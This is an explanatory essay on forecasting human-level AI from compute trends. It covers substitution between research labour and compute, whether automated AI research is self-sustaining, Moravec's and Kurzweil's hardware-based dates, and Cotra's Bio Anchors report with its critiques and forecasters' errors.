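If K is 1 and both inputs have a weight of one half, research speed approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ) as L grows without limit, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero. The ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1, and 2⁵, or 32, when ρ is −0.2. The table compares this ceiling with the effect of smaller increases in labour.

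| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Ten times as much labour makes research two to three times faster, almost regardless of the value of ρ. The dispute over ρ matters much more once AI systems do thousands of times as much work as people do now.

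To represent how easily research effort can replace compute, researchers at Epoch AI used a value of about −0.4, taken from a study of American manufacturing, and argued that progress without new hardware would soon stall. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks the right value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute would become a serious limit only in the late stages of an intelligence explosion.

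### Why Davidson expects a weaker limit

Davidson argues in part that the economic estimates do not fit automated research. They come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automating research could change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, but AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because businesses gradually reorganise to make better use of whatever is abundant. AI systems that think quickly might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

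These points make the manufacturing figure a poor guide without providing a better one. Davidson gets his own range mainly by judging how much faster research could go. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would work less than ten times as fast as today's, and rather implausible that they would work less than 30 times as fast. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and a list of things that abundant AI labour could do, such as improving every part of the software and stopping unpromising experiments early. Someone who expected smaller savings from these would choose a lower value of ρ.

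His point about how much compute experiments need is stronger. When methods become twice as efficient, developers can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability on the same chips, so the number of experiments would grow even if compute did not. A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of those.

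Davidson replies that the number of experiments the world could run at close to the scale of the largest training runs has already fallen, because those runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. He argues that if such experiments were essential, progress in methods should have slowed over the past decade. But much of the measured progress came from methods that save more compute at larger scale, so rising compute may have hidden a slowdown in discoveries.

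The ceiling also depends on the weight given to each input. Davidson gives compute a weight of one half and treats this choice as less important than ρ. If companies spend efficiently, each input's weight should roughly equal its share of the research budget at the starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a weight of about two-thirds for compute. With ρ at −0.2, that weight lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8, below the speed Davidson considers plausible.

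Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and chips to try to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. Their estimates conflicted, with compute and labour as substitutes in one version and complements in another. One of the unknowns is whether researchers need larger experiments as the largest models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies could give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, although this would be expensive. A cheaper way would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff or twice the compute.

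### How much faster research would have to be

The second equation of the Whitfill model gives a rough estimate of the speed-up needed after a halt. The table again assumes that methods were tripling every year when compute stopped growing. In the first column, λ and β are both 1, so ideas quickly get harder to find, and in the second they are both 0.5.

| Over five years with fixed compute | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = ½ |
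|---|---|---|
| Gain in methods with no speed-up | 6.5-fold | 14-fold |
| Average speed-up needed for a 243-fold gain in methods | 44 | 5 |
| Average speed-up needed to replace the lost growth in compute too | About 138,000 | About 320 |

The last row assumes that compute would otherwise have grown fivefold a year. In the harder case, automated research could not replace that growth at any of the negative values of ρ in the earlier table. In the easier case, it could only if ρ were above about −0.12. Keeping only methods on their old path is much less demanding, and in the easier case a ceiling of six would be just enough.

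These figures are illustrations, because nobody has good separate estimates of λ and β. They would be lower if experiments that needed less compute kept adding to the researchers' capacity, as Davidson expects, and higher if many good methods stopped appearing once the largest runs stopped growing.

Timing also matters, because AI systems can make up for a halt in compute growth only if they are already good at AI research when it happens or become so soon afterwards. They may not need to reach human level at everything first, because AI research is a narrower job and computers can check many of its results.

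### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 how close AI is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up their own progress with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measured AI systems' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score.

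Their calculation follows one cycle of the loop. Research effort and the quality of methods have both roughly tripled each year, so each time the quality of methods doubled, developers have needed about twice the effort to keep up the pace. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. If 4.5 more points made AI systems useful enough to double research effort, the loop could sustain its own pace. This requires about 15% more research effort for each point, and a larger increase would make progress accelerate.

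They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have had to be more than ninefold.

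Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only the human share of the work, so the effect on research overall would be smaller. But an average over more than a year may understate the value of the newest models.

The threshold of 15% is just as uncertain. It is based on a 2024 estimate that methods improve threefold a year. Anson Ho's 2026 estimate is tenfold. If that is right and research effort grew only threefold, the threshold under the same formula is about 7%, and the loop, at 9%, would already be strong enough. The finding that AI has not reached the threshold therefore depends on a growth rate that researchers cannot yet measure well.

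More direct evidence is mixed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests its researchers find the systems much more useful than before. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human work fell much more slowly.

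The agents' pattern would produce a burst of progress instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose AI can improve only a process that uses half the computation in a training run. Even if AI eliminated the computation for that process, the run would still need half as much as before. Faster research could also bring quicker gains in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, than in work that is harder to judge. Such uneven gains might not bring human-level AI much closer.

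Cunningham and colleagues also describe a slower feedback loop, in which companies earn more from better AI and spend the income on chips for the next round of training and experiments. This loop could offset some of a slowdown if chip price-performance were flat. But if factories could not increase the supply of chips, the extra revenue would mostly raise the price of existing ones.

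## What hardware trends can and cannot say about dates

People who use hardware trends to forecast human-level AI first estimate how much compute it will need. They then extrapolate how much compute a dollar will buy and how many dollars somebody will spend. The forecast date is the first year in which that spending would buy enough compute.

Suppose training a human-level AI takes 10²⁹ FLOP. At the H100 rental prices used earlier, a dollar buys roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run would cost about $100 billion. If the largest budget today is $1 billion, developers have to close a 100-fold gap.

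| What grows | Years to close the gap | Years if the AI needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance only, by 49% a year | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Spending only, doubling yearly | 6.6 | 10 |
| Price-performance by 49% and spending 3.5-fold a year | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Each step can go wrong. Estimates of the requirement differ by many orders of magnitude. Trends in prices and budgets can change. The last step holds only if somebody has working software and is willing to pay once the hardware is affordable.

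In the table, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by less than a year and a half when compute grows fast, but by almost six years when only chips improve. If hardware progress slowed, forecasters would need a much better estimate of the requirement than they have now.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Blue Gene/L was more than 25 times as fast by late 2005, so a small part of it would have been enough. Personal computers also reached that speed earlier than he expected. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, or about 5 × 10¹³ for every $1,000. The card also nearly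 meets Moravec's 1998 forecast that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, has an imaginary Moravec promise that human-level AI will arrive around 2010. Some readers objected that 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware and that he expected the AI later, perhaps around 2028. On that reading, his AI forecast has not failed yet. But by 2010 the hardware had existed for years and nobody had built the AI, so the date the hardware arrives is weak evidence of when the AI will.

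Conversely, Kurzweil could prove right about when human-level AI arrives even though he was badly wrong about the hardware he based the date on. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for the brain, around 2023. The RTX 4090 offers about 1/400 of that per $1,000. Counting operations on shorter numbers would narrow the gap perhaps tenfold but not close it. Yet his long-standing date for human-level AI, 2029, still looks possible.

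Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, explain why hardware trends are only loosely linked to the date of AI. An expert may say that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed, and use Moore's law to find the year. Moore's law is well supported, but the claim that this speed will produce AI rests on the expert's judgement.

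They distinguish "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that reliably gets results with enough effort and money, like the steady improvement of chips. Insight needs an unexpected idea, which nobody can schedule. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that was still unsolved after more than a century. Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that AI needs only grind once computers are fast enough.

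Armstrong and colleagues also looked at 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 years for non-experts'. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

Kurzweil did better on technology in general. Nine volunteers judged 172 statements he made in 1999 about the year 2009. They rated 42% true or weakly true, allowing two extra years for the predictions to come true. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive for such specific claims, though Kurzweil had scored himself at 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust his model of steadily improving computers more than his judgement.

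### Cotra's biological anchors

The most developed forecast of this kind is Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model that would have this effect if many copies of it ran.

She did not know how much compute that would take, so she used several comparisons with biology and gave each a weight. Epoch AI summarises them as follows, for the methods of 2020:

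| Anchor | What the training compute should match | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
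| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The effect of a change can be judged at once if the network predicts the next word, but it might take years if the network runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in her estimate.

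She then assumed that better methods would halve the requirement roughly every two to three years, down to a limit that depended on the anchor. The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. These assumptions gave a chance of about 8% that training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded her median date to 2050.

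In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the median to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar. She reasoned that AI that automates most AI research might soon lead to everything else, and that it could probably learn from quick feedback, since a computer can check code immediately. She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips, discounts for large buyers and better use of each chip together raised her estimate almost tenfold. By her price trend, that correction equaled about eight years of hardware progress.

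Even 2040 is later than many people now expect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compared the forecast with later measurements. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold according to Epoch AI's figures. Roughly three-quarters of the gap, on a logarithmic scale, came from better methods, which made compute about three times as effective each year instead of the 1.3 times the models had assumed. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median date moved to 2030.

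Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's result halved every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow one. Alexander thinks the error arose because matching AlexNet was an easy target and researchers had already made the simple gains. The experiments that found larger gains at larger scale suggest another cause, since the rate at AlexNet's size may not apply to models that use millions of times as much compute.

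### What passing the lifetime anchor shows

The simplest anchor has already had its test. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain that runs for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, according to Epoch AI, and training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 500 times the anchor. PaLM was not a human-level AI, so as much compute as one human upbringing was not enough with the methods of 2022.

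The result is weaker evidence about whether today's compute is enough. The top of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, gives 10²⁶ FLOP over a lifetime, which Grok 4 also passed. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP per second gives 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's total. The calculation also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the newborn brain. Passing the lifetime estimate does not show that a much larger training run would fail.

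Cotra's own figure for this anchor is 10,000 times the simple product, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. She also thought that if the simple product were enough compute, somebody would probably have built transformative AI already.

Comparing Grok 4 with her figures requires adjusting for better methods since 2020. If methods made each FLOP three times as effective every year, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. That is 12 times her lifetime figure but only 1/800 of the next anchor. The table shows how long the remaining steps would take at the recent pace, and how long they would take if compute stayed at Grok 4's level while methods kept improving threefold a year.

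| Anchor | Years after Grok 4, compute growing fivefold a year | Years after Grok 4, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2.5 | 6 |
| Genome | 3.3 | 8 |
| Medium horizon | 4.6 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 6.7 | 17 |
| Evolution | 10 | 25 |

Both columns are optimistic. The first assumes that budgets keep multiplying, and the second assumes that methods improve as fast without more compute. Neither includes Cotra's limits on how far methods could lower each requirement. Still, they give an idea of how long a halt in compute growth would delay human-level AI: about three and a half years if the short-horizon anchor is right, and 15 years if the evolution anchor is right.

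### Yudkowsky's critique and the replies

Yudkowsky rejected this method, arguing that people and machines use resources so differently that matching them on one quantity doesn't show when their abilities will match. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can run on 20 watts. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant, just as knowing how much energy a bird uses would not have helped anyone in 1900 estimate when the aeroplane would arrive.

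Yudkowsky also argued that a change of methods would probably bring the date forward. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, people had decades to find better ones. He therefore expected AI before 2050, either because current methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody replaced them. According to Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously.

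Cotra estimated when one brute-force route to transformative AI would become affordable, so her date can serve as a soft upper limit. If that route works, transformative AI should arrive by then, and a cleverer route would only bring it sooner. The limit doesn't hold if training a large model with 2020 methods would never produce transformative AI, and Cotra put the chance of that at about 20%.

In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the better conclusion and Cotra with the better description of how AI would improve. No new approach had replaced deep learning, and progress still followed measurable trends in effective compute. He adds that the strange anchors barely affected the result, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same answer.

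*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this, arguing that rough estimates work when every step is nearly right. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But one number that has nothing to do with the answer can make the product useless. The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, and the essay takes this as a sign that an unreliable process produced the other anchors too.

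The same essay argues that AI did change in the way Yudkowsky expected. Reasoning models gained abilities without the usual increase in training compute, so Cotra's measure missed part of the progress. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much it can replace larger training runs.

Yudkowsky's objection holds up well against treating an anchor as a known requirement. It is weaker against using compute trends at all, because Cotra's forecast would have come close to current expectations if she had known how fast methods improve. She could not have learned that rate from data on chips, because it is a fact about software.

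Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, called Bio Anchors little more than an assumption that Moore's law continues. If compute gets cheaper forever, people can eventually afford any amount of it. Alexander thinks this matters less than it seems to, because AI may arrive before Moore's law ends. His reply applies only to the short anchors. Later dates depend heavily on whether chips keep improving for decades, and Cotra said her price forecast was unreliable after 2040.

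### What forecasters expected of prices and budgets

Other forecasters also underestimated growth, as Cotra did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts discussed long-term risks. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their forecasts with Cotra's inputs where the two overlap, and the last column of the table adds recent estimates.

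| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | $520 million to $1 billion for Grok 4 in 2025 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months |

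Grok 4's cost is calculated from its FLOP total, using the H100 rental prices and 40% of peak speed assumed earlier. At the same prices, Llama 3.1 405B cost $46 million to $93 million in 2024, already more than the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive run.

The comparison is not entirely fair. The forecast rates cover periods that start in the mid-2020s and end in 2030, 2050 or 2100, so a few fast years cannot refute them. The tournament's price question covered ordinary retail chips and left out gains specific to AI, such as arithmetic on shorter numbers. Its methods question covered only image recognition.

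Which forecast looks more accurate also depends on how one prices compute. Hadshar found in 2023 that the superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts of FLOP per dollar were both already wrong, and that Cotra's was closer. But at the rental prices used here, a dollar buys 0.5 to 1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is close to the superforecasters' 7 × 10¹⁷ and well below Cotra's 3.8 × 10¹⁸.

Hadshar quotes forecasting teams who expected low spending because the cost of the largest training runs had stayed near $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and developers were short of text for larger models. One team suggested that researchers had recently been spending to show off. Many teams started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Within weeks of the tournament's end, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors changed their minds about what AI was worth.

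These inputs change the forecast date by decades. With the superforecasters' figures, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2050 instead of 46%, and a median around 2090. Spending growth makes the largest difference. A later model by Epoch AI estimates the compute required from scaling laws instead of biology. Replacing its default inputs with the superforecasters' moved the median from 2036 to 2065.

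The superforecasters also doubted these dates. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs. They must have doubted the model's compute requirement, or that affordable hardware would lead to such growth.

### Inputs that grew together

Even with better data on spending, nobody could tell from the trends how much compute, budgets, staff and methods each contributed to AI progress, because all four have grown or improved at fairly steady rates over the same years.

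Imagine that AI's score on some test rises 10 points a year while compute and the number of researchers both grow exponentially. One forecaster credits compute with all 10 points. Another credits compute with five and researchers with five. Both accounts fit every past year equally well, but they disagree about a slowdown:

| Compute growth on a logarithmic scale | Points a year if compute did everything | Points a year if compute did half |
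|---|---|---|
| As before | 10 | 10 |
| Halved | 5 | 7.5 |
| Stopped | 0 | 5 |

To estimate how much each input contributes to AI progress, researchers need cases in which one input changed without the others, such as experiments that train old and new designs at several sizes, or companies with similar staff and very different numbers of chips. More years in which all the inputs grow together would not help. Cause and effect also run in both directions, because impressive models attract investment that companies use to buy more chips and hire more people.

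Price-performance stalled briefly in 2023 and early 2024, but the supply of compute still grew rapidly. Forecasters can therefore use the stall to study what happens when chips stop getting cheaper during an investment boom, but they can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

If the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5-fold a year and price-performance rises 49%, compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured trend. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth. Engineers can keep making chips cheaper until they reach a physical limit, but spending can outgrow the economy only for a while.

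Cotra's ceiling of 1% of the largest economy is about $300 billion for the United States today. A budget that starts at $1 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year would reach it in less than five years. After that, if the economy grew 3% a year, compute for the largest training run would grow about 1.5-fold a year with improving chips and 3% a year without them. A halt in chip progress would therefore matter much more after spending reaches the ceiling than before. The ceiling is a guess based on past national projects, but even one ten times as high would allow less than two more years of 3.5-fold budget growth.

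Forecasters have already had to revise one such trend. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. According to Hadshar, later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Over seven years, the faster rate would lead to about 600 times as much compute as the slower one.

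### Lower bounds and conditional forecasts

Hardware trends are most reliable for ruling things out. If we know how much compute a method needs, they give the earliest year in which anyone could afford to use it. For example, simulating all of evolution with 2020 methods is far beyond any budget now, so human-level AI will not come that way soon. But this limit applies only to that method, and it moves earlier whenever somebody makes the method cheaper, as the failure of Cotra's 2050 date shows.

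Trends also support conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if compute, prices and methods change at stated rates. Whitfill and colleagues made one when they compared dates with and without a slowdown in OpenAI's compute. Readers who disagree with an assumption can see how much changing it moves the date. Marius Hobbhahn, another of Cotra's critics, objected that she had used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which prices and methods improve, and that this made her result look more certain than it was.

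Recent forecasters have mostly stopped using the brain to set the compute requirement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that updated its model in August 2026, uses METR's time horizons instead. Its first milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group estimates the time horizon such a system needs and converts it into effective compute. This ties the first milestone to measured abilities, but the group still has to judge how long a horizon is enough.

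Other forecasts extrapolate the time horizon directly and consider compute only as a reason for doubt. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the horizon doubles every 170 days, so AI would be able to do one-month tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. The post warns that growth in compute will probably start to slow near the end of that period. METR has since reported a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, the same increase would take a little over two years, so most of it would come before the expected slowdown.

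The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked for dates without a model of compute. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement in 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. On shorter-term questions, the panel again seems to have expected too little progress. Experts thought the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

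These dates are hard to compare with Cotra's because the panel's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces, so the date depends partly on chip prices, as it does under Open Philanthropy's definition.
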